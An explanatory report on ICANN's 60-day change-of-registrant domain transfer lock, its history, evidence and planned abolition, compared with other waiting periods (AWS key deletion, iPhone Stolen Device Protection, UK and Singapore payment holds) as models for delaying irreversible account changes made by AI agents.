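# Waiting Periods for Irreversible Account Changes by AI Agents, with the ICANN 60-Day Transfer Lock as a Model

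## What does the ICANN 60-day lock do?

The 60-day change-of-registrant lock normally stops an internet domain name from being transferred to another registration company for 60 days after a change to the owner's name, organisation or email address on record. The change itself stays in effect, and the domain's website and email keep working. To protect against theft, the lock prevents a thief who has broken into an owner's account and entered new details from immediately transferring the domain, and the company that recorded the change can still reverse it.

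The registrant is the person or organisation that holds a domain, and the registrar is the company that manages the registration. The registry operates the central database for all domains with a given ending, as VeriSign does for .com. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, accredits registrars, contracts with registries and binds both to common policies. Neither ICANN nor the registry has a contract with the registrant, so a registrant who loses a domain turns first to the registrar. It therefore matters a great deal whether that registrar still manages the domain. OpenSRS, a wholesale seller of domain registrations, reported that ICANN's Board adopted a plan to abolish the lock in 2026, but the rules in force since 1 December 2016 apply until ICANN carries out the plan.

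The lock is relevant to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act on a person's behalf, for example by calling services or changing settings. To do this, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on an account. A service that receives a valid credential cannot easily tell whether the owner wanted the action, the agent misunderstood its instructions, or an attacker has taken over the agent. Domain registrars have long had much the same problem with people. One of their remedies is a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before a requested action can be completed. Services could impose a similar wait on agents' irreversible actions.

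### Why thieves move a domain

On 14 January 2005, someone took panix.com from Public Access Networks Corporation (Panix), a New York internet provider with thousands of customers. The fullest account is *Domain Name Hijacking* (2005), by ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, a volunteer panel that advises ICANN's Board. A reseller for the registrar Melbourne IT submitted a request to move the domain there from Panix's registrar, Dotster. Melbourne IT relied on the reseller to get the owner's approval, but the reseller never asked for it. Dotster did not warn Panix, and the rules at the time did not require it to. After the transfer, the reseller had the domain pointed at different servers, and Panix's customers lost their email and other services.

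Panix noticed the hijacking at about 1 a.m. on Saturday 15 January, when neither registrar had office staff on duty. Its engineers asked for help on public mailing lists and, around 5 p.m., reached a senior Melbourne IT employee whose mobile number was on the company's website. That night Panix warned its customers that recovery might take until Monday. Mark Jeftovic (2005) forwarded the warning to a registrars' mailing list under the title *Re: panix.com hijacked*. Melbourne IT restored the old settings at about 5:30 p.m. on Sunday, more than 40 hours after Panix noticed the problem. On Monday, Bruce Tonkin (2005) of Melbourne IT reported on the same list that the transfer back to Dotster was complete.

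This case was easy because nobody disputed who owned the domain and both registrars cooperated. Geoff Mulligan, the owner of HZ.com, had a harder time that winter. His domain moved to a new registrar on 7 January 2005, and he noticed only on 15 February, when he happened to look up its record. His old registrar demanded proof that he had been the registrant on the day of the transfer, which its own records could not show. Mulligan got the domain back because a colleague reached the chief executive of the new registrar, whose staff had noticed about 80 other domains arriving under the same suspicious owner.

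By contrast, hushmail.com stayed at its registrar, Network Solutions, when an attacker seized it in April 2005. The attacker talked a Network Solutions support agent into changing a contact address, then reset the account password and redirected the website. Hushmail's chief technology officer logged in through a billing contact that the attacker had overlooked and restored the settings. Most customers had correct service again within 16 hours. The recovery was partly luck, because Hushmail's staff could not have made the repair themselves if the attacker had also replaced the billing contact. Even so, Hushmail had to deal with only one registrar, which held the account's full history.

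After a thief transfers a stolen domain, control of its entry in the registry's database passes from the old registrar to the new one, which has never dealt with the victim and has the thief as a customer. The evidence is split between two companies, perhaps on two continents, and another transfer adds a third. The industry calls repeated quick transfers "registrar hopping". Murphy (2025), in *ICANN to kill off 60-day domain transfer lock*, describes the lock as a measure against thieves who move stolen names to disreputable registrars, out of their victims' reach.

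The change-of-registrant lock addresses a common method of theft, in which the thief first replaces the owner's contact details at the current registrar and then uses the new details to approve a transfer. It would not have saved panix.com, which was stolen through the transfer itself. When ICANN's *Final Report on IRTP Part B PDP* (2011) appeared, the transfer rules did not cover changes of registrant, although such changes were often part of hijackings.

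### Three restrictions of the same length

Three separate 60-day restrictions, easily mistaken for one rule, can stop registrants from moving a domain between registrars. They differ in what triggers them and who requires them. ICANN's *Transfer Policy*, the main text of the rules, makes only one compulsory.

| What starts the 60 days | ICANN's policy | Registry contracts | Exceptions in ICANN's policy |
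|---|---|---|---|
| First registration of the domain | The registrar may refuse a transfer | Some require the restriction | None needed, since refusal is optional |
| Transfer from another registrar | The registrar may refuse a further transfer | Some require the restriction | A return to the previous registrar, if both registrars agree or a dispute decision orders it |
| Change of registrant | The registrar must refuse a transfer | Not the source of the rule | A waiver, if the registrar offers one and the registrant takes it before requesting the change |

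The middle column explains much of the confusion among registrants. Konings (2012), in *Final Report on the Inter-Registrar Transfer Policy*, describes the first two restrictions as optional grounds for refusing a transfer, but notes that many registry agreements, such as the one for .org, prohibit these transfers. A later ICANN working group complained in *Additional Topics* that the result was inconsistent across the industry. A registrant might be able to transfer one new domain but not another, depending on the top-level domain. Apart from these three restrictions, registrars may not refuse a transfer because of the registration's age.

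### Changing the registrant, step by step

ICANN's rules define a change of registrant as a material change to the registrant's name or organisation, or any change to the registrant's email address. Correcting "oJhn Smith" to "John Smith" does not count as material, though a registrar may choose to treat it that way. An owner whose email address changes after switching providers triggers the full change-of-registrant procedure, even though there has been no sale and the same person is both the old and the new registrant.

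1. The registrar checks that the domain is eligible. A pending ownership dispute or a court order against the change ends the matter here, as does an expired registration that the registrant can no longer renew.
2. The registrar obtains the new registrant's confirmation, or that of a designated agent, someone with authority to approve the change for a registrant.
3. The registrar advises the old registrant that anyone who also wants to change registrars should do that first, to avoid the lock.
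4. The registrar obtains the old registrant's confirmation, again either directly or through a designated agent.
5. Within one day of receiving both confirmations, the registrar makes the change.
6. Before the change or within one day after it, the registrar sends a notice to both the old and the new registrant. The notice must explain the request, list the domains, supply a contact for questions and mention the lock or its waiver.
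7. The registrar blocks transfers to other registrars for 60 days.

If either confirmation is missing when the registrar's deadline passes, the request lapses. The registrar can set that deadline at up to 60 days, a limit unrelated to the 60-day lock.

Both confirmations must come through what ICANN calls a "secure mechanism". ICANN suggests that registrars consider checks based on information that nobody could learn from inside the account or from public records, such as a code sent by text message to the owner's phone. But it also accepts a code sent by email, which an intruder who reads the owner's email could return. A notice to the owner of an account that an AI agent operates would have the same weakness if it went to a mailbox the agent can open. Such an owner needs a separate channel that the agent cannot read or alter with its credentials.

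A registrar may let the registrant opt out of the lock, but only before the request for a change. ICANN's *Frequently Asked Questions* rule out an opt-out once the 60 days have begun. A footnote to the policy makes this slightly less clear, since it allows registrars to set conditions for "removal of the lock", such as a wait of five business days. The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, because once the change has gone through, a thief may control the account and could waive the protection.

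An early waiver is not safe either. OpenSRS emails the old registrant to ask them to approve or decline the change, and offers the opt-out in the same message. Anyone who controls that mailbox can therefore approve the change and waive the lock at the same time. The later working group raised this objection in *Additional Topics* when it considered waivers for the other two restrictions, noting that a fraudster could approve the opt-out, making the lock useless.

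### Moving to another registrar

If none of the 60-day restrictions applies, a registrant who wants to leave may still have to remove an ordinary transfer block, which many domains carry. The registrant can have this block removed at any time, unlike the 60-day lock. The registrant also needs an authorisation code, in effect a password for that one domain. A registrar without a self-service page for these steps must lift the block and provide the code within five calendar days. Registrars may not make either step harder than changing the contact details or the domain's server settings. This rule stops registrars from obstructing customers who want to leave, but it also means that a thief who can change the owner's email address can usually get the code the same way.

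The registrant gives the code to the new registrar, which submits it to the registry with a transfer command. The registry checks the code and alerts both registrars. ICANN's rules require the new registrar to get the registrant's authorisation on a standard form before submitting the code, but ICANN has deferred enforcement since January 2020 and waives the requirement where the new registrar cannot see the registration data. Much of the protection therefore comes from the old registrar, which has 24 hours from the registry's alert to message the registrant and ask for confirmation.

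The old registrar then has five calendar days to refuse the transfer. It may refuse if there is an objection (an owner's instruction to cancel or reverse the step), evidence of fraud, or a reasonable dispute over who the registrant is. If the registrant does not answer and the registrar does not refuse, the transfer goes ahead. ICANN explicitly prohibits a registrar from refusing a transfer because the registrant failed to respond.

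This is the reverse of the rule for a change of registrant, where silence ends the request. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee explains that ICANN wrote the transfer rules, in force since November 2004, after frequent complaints that registrars were refusing to let customers leave. If a transfer needed a positive answer through the old registrar, that registrar could keep customers by making it hard to answer. The default puts owners who miss the message at risk. The committee gives an example from Germany, under the separate rules for .de. A teenager requested the transfer of eBay.de "on a lark", the German registry sent an automated alert to eBay's registrar, nobody replied, and the transfer went through. The rightful holder got the domain back after about 40 hours.

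The 60-day lock protects an owner when a thief has already changed the email address on record. The message about a pending transfer goes to the new address, so the five days for objection pass without the owner hearing of it. The lock still stops the transfer, because the recent change of address is enough to trigger it. A thief can avoid the lock by requesting the transfer before changing the record and hoping that the owner overlooks one email in five days. Registrars must recommend the same order of steps to honest customers who want to avoid the lock.

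### Getting a domain back after a transfer

After panix.com, the committee recommended an emergency line between registrars, and the policy now requires every registrar to maintain one. This Transfer Emergency Action Contact is a telephone number or other real-time channel for urgent transfer problems. Only registrars, registries and ICANN may use the channel, so the victim has to persuade the old registrar to use it. A person at the new registrar must give a first response within four hours, but the dispute itself may take much longer to settle.

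The registry can undo a transfer and restore the old registrar, but not on its own judgement. ICANN requires it to act in four situations:

- both registrars agree that the transfer was a mistake or broke the rules;
- a dispute-resolution body has made a final determination;
- a court has ordered the reversal;
- the old registrar has documented that the new one failed to answer the emergency contact in time.

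The registry then normally has five calendar days to put the domain back, or fourteen after a decision in a dispute brought before the registry itself. So a victim whose domain has moved needs the new registrar to agree or miss its deadline, or needs a ruling. If the domain is still with the original registrar, that registrar can correct its own record and send the correction to the registry without any of these steps, once it is satisfied that the complaint is genuine. The policy does not specify how a victim should prove the complaint or how quickly the registrar must act.

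### Delay before effect and lock after change

The 60-day lock only prevents the domain from being transferred to another registrar. This keeps it at the one company that can reverse a change of registrant without anyone else's help. The lock does not delay the change itself, which takes effect within a day of the two confirmations. It also does not prevent changes to the domain's server settings, so a thief who becomes the registrant can point the website at a fake copy or read incoming mail on the first day.

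The domain rules thus have two kinds of waiting period. In a delay before effect, the requested action does not happen until the wait is over. The five days before a transfer are a delay of this kind, and an objection during that time stops the domain from moving. In a lock after change, the change happens first, and the wait applies to a later step that would make it irreversible. The 60 days after a change of registrant are a lock of this kind.

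A delay before effect prevents the harm if the owner objects in time, but every honest customer has to wait for the change they requested. A lock after change gives honest customers what they asked for immediately and inconveniences only those who want to take the next step soon, but it leaves a thief in possession until the owner notices. A lock also works only if the change is still reversible once complete and an identifiable later step ends that reversibility. Domain registration meets this condition because registrars are separate companies. If an AI agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, there is nothing left to lock, so only a delay before effect could help.

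### Why 60 days?

According to the record, 60 days was chosen because it was already in use. The working group behind the 2012 report reviewed the existing rule that allowed a transfer to be refused within 60 days of an earlier transfer, and concluded that it should also apply after a change of registrant. Konings also records that various registrars were already locking domains for 60 days after such a change, on their own initiative. When ICANN invited comments on the draft that year, it asked whether a change of registrant should lead to a 60-day restriction at all. The group's stated purpose was to "contain" changes of registrant within a single registrar so that victims could recover hijacked domains more easily, which would justify a lock of 30 or 90 days just as well.

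The group also could not have worked the figure out from experience. Its predecessor had looked for reliable data on how often hijackings occurred and found none, let alone data on how long owners took to notice. *Additional Topics* does include arguments about length, from a later working group that considered 10, 30 and 60 days for the restrictions after registration and after transfer. Some members wanted the period to cover at least one credit-card billing cycle, because fraudulent payments tend to be discovered when the statement arrives. Others wanted enough time for a complainant to prepare and file a dispute. The later group settled on 30 days for both restrictions.

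## Did the lock stop thefts, and why is ICANN abolishing it?

Nobody has measured how many thefts the lock after a change of registrant prevented. ICANN is abolishing it because a working group found that it frustrated registrants and had no demonstrated effect on theft. The evidence of frustration is fairly good, but the evidence on theft is thin, and most of it would look much the same whether or not the lock worked. The same package of changes makes a 30-day lock compulsory after a domain's first registration and after each transfer between registrars, so ICANN is not giving up on waiting periods.

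### From the review to the Board's vote

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) makes ICANN's policy for domain endings such as .com. According to *GNSO Transfer Policy Review*, a 2019 briefing for the leaders of its Council, an earlier working group had recommended that registrars and ICANN start gathering data for a future review of the transfer rules. ICANN's *Revised Inter-Registrar Transfer Policy (IRTP) Status Report* (2019) included the figures available by then, and in it ICANN's staff identified the 60-day lock as one of the problems. The Council opened the review on 18 February 2021.

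The new working group spent three and a half years reviewing the transfer policy. GNSO's *Final Report on the Transfer Policy Review Policy Development Process* (2025), dated 4 February, contains 47 recommendations, each with the group's full consensus. Recommendation 26.4 calls for ending the 60-day lock after a change of registrant, along with its waiver. The GNSO Council approved all 47 unanimously on 12 March 2025.

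That left the Board little choice, because ICANN's bylaws require it to adopt a policy backed by a supermajority of the Council unless more than two-thirds of the Board finds the policy against the interests of ICANN or its community. The Board still took more than a year. In a letter of 25 May 2026, Smigelski (2026) complained that the review had been pending since April 2025 and that outsiders could not tell when the Board would finish.

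*Singapore Office Lease Renewal* (2026), a bundle of ICANN papers named after its first item, contains the resolution proposed for the Board's meeting on 7 June 2026. The resolution adopts the recommendations and directs ICANN's chief executive to implement them "subject to prioritization", but sets no effective date. After ICANN's meeting in Seville that month, OpenSRS's *ICANN86 Policy Recap* confirmed the adoption and said that a team could now start turning the recommendations into policy language. When the Council voted in March 2025, Murphy guessed that the changes were at least 18 months from going live, and almost 15 months passed before the Board adopted them. Registrars must keep applying the lock until the new policy takes effect.

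### What the working group knew about theft

ICANN's compliance department, which enforces its contracts with registrars and registries, gave the group its complaint counts for September 2020 to October 2023.

| Subject of the complaint | Received | Closed as invalid | Sent on to the registrar or registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised change of registrant | 205 | 169 | 42 |
| Unauthorised transfer between registrars | 780 | 679 | 88 |

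The rows add up to 211 (169 plus 42), not 205, and the group did not explain the difference. It considered the number of complaints low relative to the number of domains and transfers worldwide. A rough calculation supports this view. In a presentation of the status report, ICANN gave an average of about 414,000 transfers a month between 2009 and 2017. At that rate, registrars would have completed nearly 16 million transfers in the 38 months that the complaints cover, or about 180,000 for each transfer complaint that ICANN sent on.

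But complaints to ICANN are a poor measure of theft. The GNSO group acknowledged that registrars may settle most hijackings themselves. It asked for data on those cases but received none. Some complaints that ICANN closed as invalid may also have come from real victims. The group noted elsewhere in its report that a thief can break into an account, change the contact details, obtain the transfer code and move the domain while technically complying with the transfer rules. ICANN's compliance staff might then find no violation to pursue.

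A more basic problem with using these counts to judge the lock is that they all come from years when it was in force. A low count could mean that few thieves were trying, or that many were trying and the lock was stopping them. The group couldn't tell which, because it had no comparison with domains without the lock.

Older figures do not show whether the lock stopped thefts. ICANN found that transfer-related complaints to its compliance department generally fell between 2012 and 2018. That period starts about four years before the lock took effect, so the lock cannot explain the whole decline, and the complaints cover all kinds of transfer problems. In 2018, registrars began hiding registrants' names and email addresses from public lookup tools because of European privacy law. Members of the working group had the impression that reports of theft dropped noticeably afterwards. If they are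 right, the lock, then less than two years old, may have contributed. But hiding the addresses is at least as good an explanation, since thieves had used the public record to find which email accounts to attack.

ICANN could have gathered better evidence. Some registrars offer the waiver and others do not, so ICANN could have compared thefts at the two kinds of registrar, allowing for differences in their customers. Registrars could also have recorded how often a locked domain turned out to be stolen and how many days the owner took to complain, which would also have helped ICANN set the length of the lock. The group suggested that better data collection might help future reviews.

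### Thefts that leave no record

Compla
int counts can miss thefts that the lock prevents. Suppose a thief takes over an account and replaces the owner's email address, but the lock then blocks transfers of the domain for 60 days. In the third week, the owner notices and has the registrar restore the old details. No unauthorised transfer has taken place, so the owner has no reason to complain to ICANN. A thief who knows about the lock and chooses an easier target leaves even less evidence.

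For this reason, the lack of proof that the lock worked is weak evidence that it did not. The group concluded that the available data did not clearly show that the lock "demonstrably reduces instances of domain hijacking", and that the lock appeared to be a greater source of frustration than of proven security. It did not conclude that the lock was useless.

Still, the registrars' silence is some evidence that the lock did not regularly save domains, because they would have handled the rescues. The registrars in the group also joined the consensus to abolish it. The lock brings them support calls from angry customers, but it also keeps customers from leaving, so a registrar concerned only with revenue might have wanted to keep it. Registrars had been sceptical of the rules for years. In the survey for the status report, RrSG, the group that represents registrars within ICANN, rated the transfer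 policy 6 or 7 out of 10 for effectiveness and commented that some of its processes were unnecessary and did not prevent hijacking.

The lock probably did not stop large numbers of thefts, and nobody can say whether it stopped a few or a few hundred.

### The reasons for ending it

The burden on honest registrants is easier to see. ICANN's support centre reported that the transfer questions it received were mostly about the 60-day lock or getting a transfer code. Registrants did not understand the lock and were annoyed that they could not remove it. Registrars complained that it held up corporate acquisitions, where a buyer takes over many domains and wants them all at one registrar. The working group also pointed out that most changes that trigger the lock involve no new owner, such as a new name after marriage or a new email address.

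Even a lock that stops some thefts can block many honest transfers. The real rates are unknown, but if one change of registrant in 100,000 were a theft and the lock rescued half of the victims, registrars would impose 200,000 locks for each domain saved. Most of the owners would never notice, since only about 3% of domains change registrars in a year, or about 0.5% in 60 days. But the lock would still block transfers by about 1,000 honest owners for each domain it saved. The true ratio would probably be worse, because people who buy a domain often want to move it to their usual registrar. Whether the lock is worthwhile depends on the value of the stolen domain, because a two-month wait is a nuisance to most owners, but a company that loses its main domain may lose its email and its sales.

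The GNSO group also argued that the lock gave little protection in practice, for several reasons of uneven quality.

The strongest criticism of the lock is that registrars commonly waived it themselves, acting as the registrant's designated agent. Registrants did not always know that they had delegated this power. The group thought this practice had left the lock with negligible or no security value. The criticism is serious, but it applies to the waiver, and ICANN could have kept the lock and let only the registrant waive it. A waiting period for AI agents could have the same problem, because an agent with standing authority to approve its owner's changes could routinely waive the wait.

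The group also objected that the lock does not prevent the initial break-in. That is true, but the lock was only meant to help afterwards. In the same passage, the group noted that registrars often cannot tell that someone has taken over an account until the owner complains. This is an argument for having a lock, because the owner needs time to complain.

Another argument was that the 60-day lock is unnecessary because a registrar can put an ordinary transfer block on a domain at any time. But a thief who controls the account can have the ordinary block removed, though not the 60-day lock once the change has gone through.

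Finally, the group relied on other protections. Contact data has been hidden since 2018, and the group's own package includes stronger transfer codes, notices and 30-day locks. Hiding the data probably makes break-ins rarer, but it does not help an owner once someone has broken into the account.

### The case for keeping some lock

Few people argued for keeping the lock when ICANN invited comments in 2025. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) lists eleven submissions, one of them apparently sent by mistake. Four broadly supported the package. Two individuals asked ICANN to cut a 60-day lock to 30 days but didn't make clear which of the three locks they meant. RrSG supported the package but worried that the looser rules might let a registrant change the contact details during a dispute over the domain. ICANN replied that the rules for such disputes already forbid this.

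Only one commenter, Leap of Faith Financial Services, urged the Board to reject the report. George Kirikos, who wrote its submission, said that registrars had dominated the working group and that the group had dismissed bolder ideas. One was a "push-based" system, in which the old registrar would send a domain to a chosen destination instead of letting the new one claim it with a code. According to ICANN's summary, he complained that the package did too little for security, but he did not specifically defend the 60-day lock.

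The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers disputes over domains that infringe trademarks, wanted registrars to freeze domains reliably while a dispute was pending. It said that ambiguity about what "locking" meant had led to many improper transfers. But in comments that *Additional Topics* quotes, WIPO also complained that 60-day restrictions had kept trademark owners who won their cases from receiving the domain, because it had recently been registered or transferred. WIPO's experience supports locks imposed because of a known dispute more than locks that apply to everyone.

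A stronger argument for the lock is that stolen domains are hard to recover, by the GNSO group's own account. Only registrars can bring a case under ICANN's procedure for transfer disputes. If the victim's old registrar won't file one, the victim can complain to ICANN, which cannot reverse a transfer, or go to court, which may cost too much. The group considered a "fast undo" for stolen domains but could not agree on one, so it asked the GNSO to study a new procedure for registrants. ICANN is therefore removing a barrier to theft before it has created the remedy that would make the barrier less important. The same package gives registrars 24 hours instead of four to answer an emergency call about a transfer, partly because some registrars had abused the shorter deadline.

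The group could also have shortened the 60-day lock and given it exceptions like those in its new 30-day lock after a transfer. Those exceptions cover documented purchases and the consolidation of a portfolio, the cases that made the 60-day lock so unpopular. The report does not explain why the group chose to abolish the old lock instead, beyond the general view that the other measures would be enough.

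### What replaces the lock

The new rules remove the requirement that the old and new registrants confirm a change, partly because an intruder in the owner's email account could confirm it anyway. The registrar must still tell the registrant, within 24 hours of the change, what changed, when, and how to start a reversal. If the email address has changed, the notice must go to the previous address, and the registrar may also send a text message.

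This does not improve on the present rules, which already require the registrar to notify the old registrant within a day. In one respect it is weaker, because registrars may now let registrants turn the notices off. The notices are on by default when a domain is registered or transferred from another registrar. A registrar that offers the option must warn the registrant of the consequences and keep a record showing that the request came from the registrant. It may also refuse to let anyone turn off notices about a change of email address, which would be sensible. But the recommendation does not require the registrar to wait before acting on a request to turn notices off, or to send a message confirming that they are off. A thief who passes the registrar's check could therefore turn off the notices first and then change the email address.

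The changes to the transfer code are more substantial. At present, a code can sit in an old email for months, and anyone who finds it can use it. Under the new rules, the registrar creates a code only when the registrant or a representative asks for it. The code must be too random to guess, it works once, and the registry cancels it after 336 hours, or 14 days. (The figure is 36 hours in a summary for the Board, but 336 in the recommendation itself.) The registrar or the registry can cancel it sooner if there has been a break-in. Within 10 minutes of issuing a code, the registrar must notify the registrant and explain how to cancel it.

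These rules should stop thefts that depend on a leaked or guessed code. They do much less against a thief who is already inside the account and can request a new code. The 10-minute notice goes to the contact details on record when someone requests the code, so a thief who has already changed the email address receives it.

The table follows such a thief through the old and new rules.

| The thief's step | Rules now in force | Rules the Board has adopted |
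|---|---|---|
| Replaces the owner's email address | Both registrants must confirm; both receive a notice | No confirmation; a notice goes to the old address, unless the owner has opted out |
| Requests a transfer code | No special notice | A notice within 10 minutes, to the new address |
| Requests a transfer | The registrar must refuse for 60 days, unless someone has waived the lock | The transfer can go ahead; the registrar asks for objections at the new address |
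| Tries to move the domain again | The registrar may refuse for 60 days, and some registries require it | The registrar must refuse for 30 days, with exceptions |

For an owner who has not waived the lock, the time the original registrar has to undo a theft on its own shrinks from more than 60 days to the few days a transfer takes. The notice to the old address becomes the owner's main chance to prevent the transfer. If the owner misses it, or the thief can also read that mailbox, the domain will probably be transferred before anyone objects.

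After that, the 30-day lock keeps the domain at the new registrar, which prevents registrar hopping. Unlike the old restriction after a transfer, it applies everywhere. It also covers thefts without a change of registrant, such as that of panix.com. In these respects it is the better rule, but it starts only once the domain has left the registrar that knows the victim.

Some members of the group would have accepted a lock of only 10 days after registration. Their opponents worried about cases like the one in *Additional Topics*, in which a trademark owner files a complaint on day 11 and the holder moves the domain to another registrar before the first one freezes it. Others replied that the same thing could happen on day 31, and that a dispute can continue at the new registrar anyway.

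The post-registration lock has no provision for early removal, but the new registrar can lift the post-transfer lock early if the registrant asks and gives a reasonable basis. Examples of a reasonable basis include a purchase, a return to the old registrar, and a "well informed, documented, clearly intentional request by the registrant". The last example is broad, and because the thief is the registrant on record after a theft, a careless registrar might accept a well-written request from the thief.

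Thirty days may also be too short for some owners. Geoff Mulligan discovered the loss of HZ.com 39 days after the transfer, when the domain was still at the registrar that had received it. A 30-day lock would have expired nine days earlier, leaving the thief free to move the domain again. The new rules would also have required Mulligan's old registrar to give a detailed written justification for calling the emergency contact, because more than 30 days had passed since the loss.

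## What have other waiting periods achieved?

Other waiting periods have worked best where someone was already checking for problems. The clearest figures come from software packages, where most of the best-known malicious releases of recent years were discovered within a week. Users who waited a week before installing new versions would have avoided them. Banks, Apple and Amazon explain their rules in detail but publish much less about results, and they usually combine waits with several other protections.

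| What has to wait | How long | Who finds out | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of an encryption key at AWS | 7 to 30 days | Anyone who reads the account's log or depends on the key | Anyone with permission to cancel |
| Sensitive changes on an iPhone away from familiar places | 1 hour | The owner, who misses the phone | The owner, from another device |
| A suspicious bank payment in the UK | Up to four business days | The payer | The bank |
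| High-risk actions after someone sets up a new banking token in Singapore | At least 12 hours | The customer | The customer, through the bank |
| A payment that drains a large account in Singapore | 24 hours | The customer | The customer |
| A withdrawal from an optimistic rollup, a network built on a blockchain | About 7 days | Anyone who checks the public record | Anyone who can prove an error |
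| Installation of a new software release | Set by the user, often some days | Researchers who scan new releases | The site that distributes the package |

### Deleting an encryption key

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, stores encryption keys for its customers. Deleting a key normally makes the data it protects permanently unreadable, so customers cannot delete one immediately. They must schedule the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 days as the default. A separate AWS service for payment keys allows waits of 3 to 180 days, with a default of seven.

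The key stops working as soon as the customer schedules the deletion. This is the most useful part of the design, because any program that needs the key will fail while AWS can still restore the key. An engineer who never reads the account's log will probably notice a broken program. In effect, AWS has split deletion into a reversible step that happens immediately and an irreversible one that has to wait. Other services could do the same with actions that seem to leave nothing to lock.

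AWS also records the scheduled deletion in the log. The customer can choose to set an alarm for attempts to use the key during the wait. Before accepting the request, the AWS console warns the customer how many of the selected keys were recently in use. Anyone with the right permission can cancel the deletion before the wait ends. AWS's *Cancel key deletion* explains that the key then comes back disabled, so someone must re-enable it.

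Sometimes the waiting period ends before any failure shows that a key is still needed. Many AWS services use the customer's key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the data. They can keep working until they next need the first key, so a system that needs it once a quarter could run normally through all 30 days. Other keys come in pairs, with a public half that people can copy and use outside AWS. After AWS deletes the private half, those people can keep encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read. They see no error, and AWS's alarms cannot detect that they are still using the public half.

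AWS's guide does not include figures on how many customers have recovered a key this way. The wait does little harm when the customer has finished with the key. When the deletion is a mistake or an attack, programs may fail on the first day instead of the thirtieth, but somebody can still end the outage, which is much better than losing the key permanently.

### An hour's delay on a stolen iPhone

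People notice a missing phone much sooner than a changed domain record, so a short wait can be enough. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a feature aimed at thieves who have both the phone and its passcode. Away from familiar places such as home or work, users must pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass a second scan, and they cannot use the passcode in place of either scan. This applies to changing the Apple Account password or the passcode, adding a new face or fingerprint, and signing out of the account.

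During that hour, the owner can go to iCloud.com on another device and mark the phone as lost. A thief away from familiar places cannot turn off this Lost Mode without a face or fingerprint scan. Turning off Stolen Device Protection away from those places also takes an hour. ICANN's new rules, by contrast, require no wait before a registrar turns off notices of account changes.

The delay's contribution to the protection is hard to estimate. A thief who knows only the passcode fails the first scan and never reaches the delay. The delay helps mainly against a thief who can pass the scan once, perhaps by forcing the owner to look at the phone, because that thief would have to keep the owner there for an hour to pass the second scan. Apple's page gives no figures for thefts prevented by either measure.

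Waiting periods burden people with ordinary technical problems. *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection*, a help page from the University System of New Hampshire, warns that customers must wait an hour before common troubleshooting steps such as signing out of an account. Staff at the university system's walk-up desks cannot properly help someone whose phone enforces the delay.

Apple reduces the inconvenience to owners by dropping the extra requirements at familiar locations. These can include home, work and other places where the owner regularly uses the phone, so the default gives little protection against a colleague who steals the phone. Owners can set the delay to apply everywhere.

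### Suspicious payments in the UK

British banks must normally complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, but since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold a suspicious one until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, explains the rule in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

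The rule targets scams that trick customers into making the payment themselves, so checking their passwords does not help. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes a Treasury minister who wanted banks to have time to "break the fraudster's spell".

A bank can hold a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual-looking payment is not enough by itself. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank, and must release the money as soon as it is satisfied. By the same deadline, it must normally tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the payer needs to do. The FCA thinks banks will probably need staff available by phone or in a branch to answer questions.

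Banks also have a modest financial reason to avoid careless holds. If a held payment makes a customer late with a credit-card bill, the bank must cover the resulting interest and charges, even if it eventually sends the money. It does not have to compensate the customer for a missed investment.

The guidance also covers payment initiation services, companies that order payments from a customer's bank with the customer's permission. They are the nearest thing in these rules to an AI agent. Banks should treat their orders like the customer's own unless there is good evidence for doing otherwise. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation complained that these companies could not cancel a held payment and might not know about it. A shop might assume the payment had failed and keep the goods, but the money would arrive days later. The FCA did not require banks to notify the companies. A program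 that treats a delayed payment as a failed one could also try again and pay twice.

The FCA had no results when it published the guidance. It planned to start with data from its existing supervision of firms and consult later on permanent monitoring. It told banks to record why they held each payment, for how long and whether they eventually sent it. Such records could show how many honest payments banks hold for each fraudulent one they stop, a ratio ICANN never learned for its transfer lock.

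### Cooling-off periods in Singapore

In December 2021, a text-message scam tricked about 469 customers of OCBC, a Singapore bank, into entering their login details on a fake website, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to tighten digital banking security*. A thief with those details could try to set up a digital token, the software that approves transactions, on another phone. The following month, Singapore's financial regulator and its banking association, MAS and ABS (2022), announced that banks would wait at least 12 hours before activating a new token.

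The rule originally delayed the change itself, but banks now let the change take effect immediately and block high-risk activities for the next 12 hours. According to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the 12 hours start when someone activates a token or logs in on a new device. Mondaq's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* gives adding a payee and changing contact details as examples of the blocked activities. Customers can therefore start using a new phone immediately, but a thief who logs in on a new phone cannot add a payee until the 12 hours are over.

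This helps much less when victims make the transfer themselves, as they did in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). ABS's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes a second wait that can help these victims too. It covers accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a payment would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours. The bank does the same with later payments, apart from exempt ones such as regular bills. It sends a held payment when the wait ends unless the customer cancels it through the bank's app, website or contact centre.

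Customers cannot easily waive the wait. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* does not allow them to opt out, and ABS's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) say that they cannot approve recipients in advance. Someone with an urgent payment must verify it with the bank at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. This is much safer than OpenSRS's email waiver for the domain lock.

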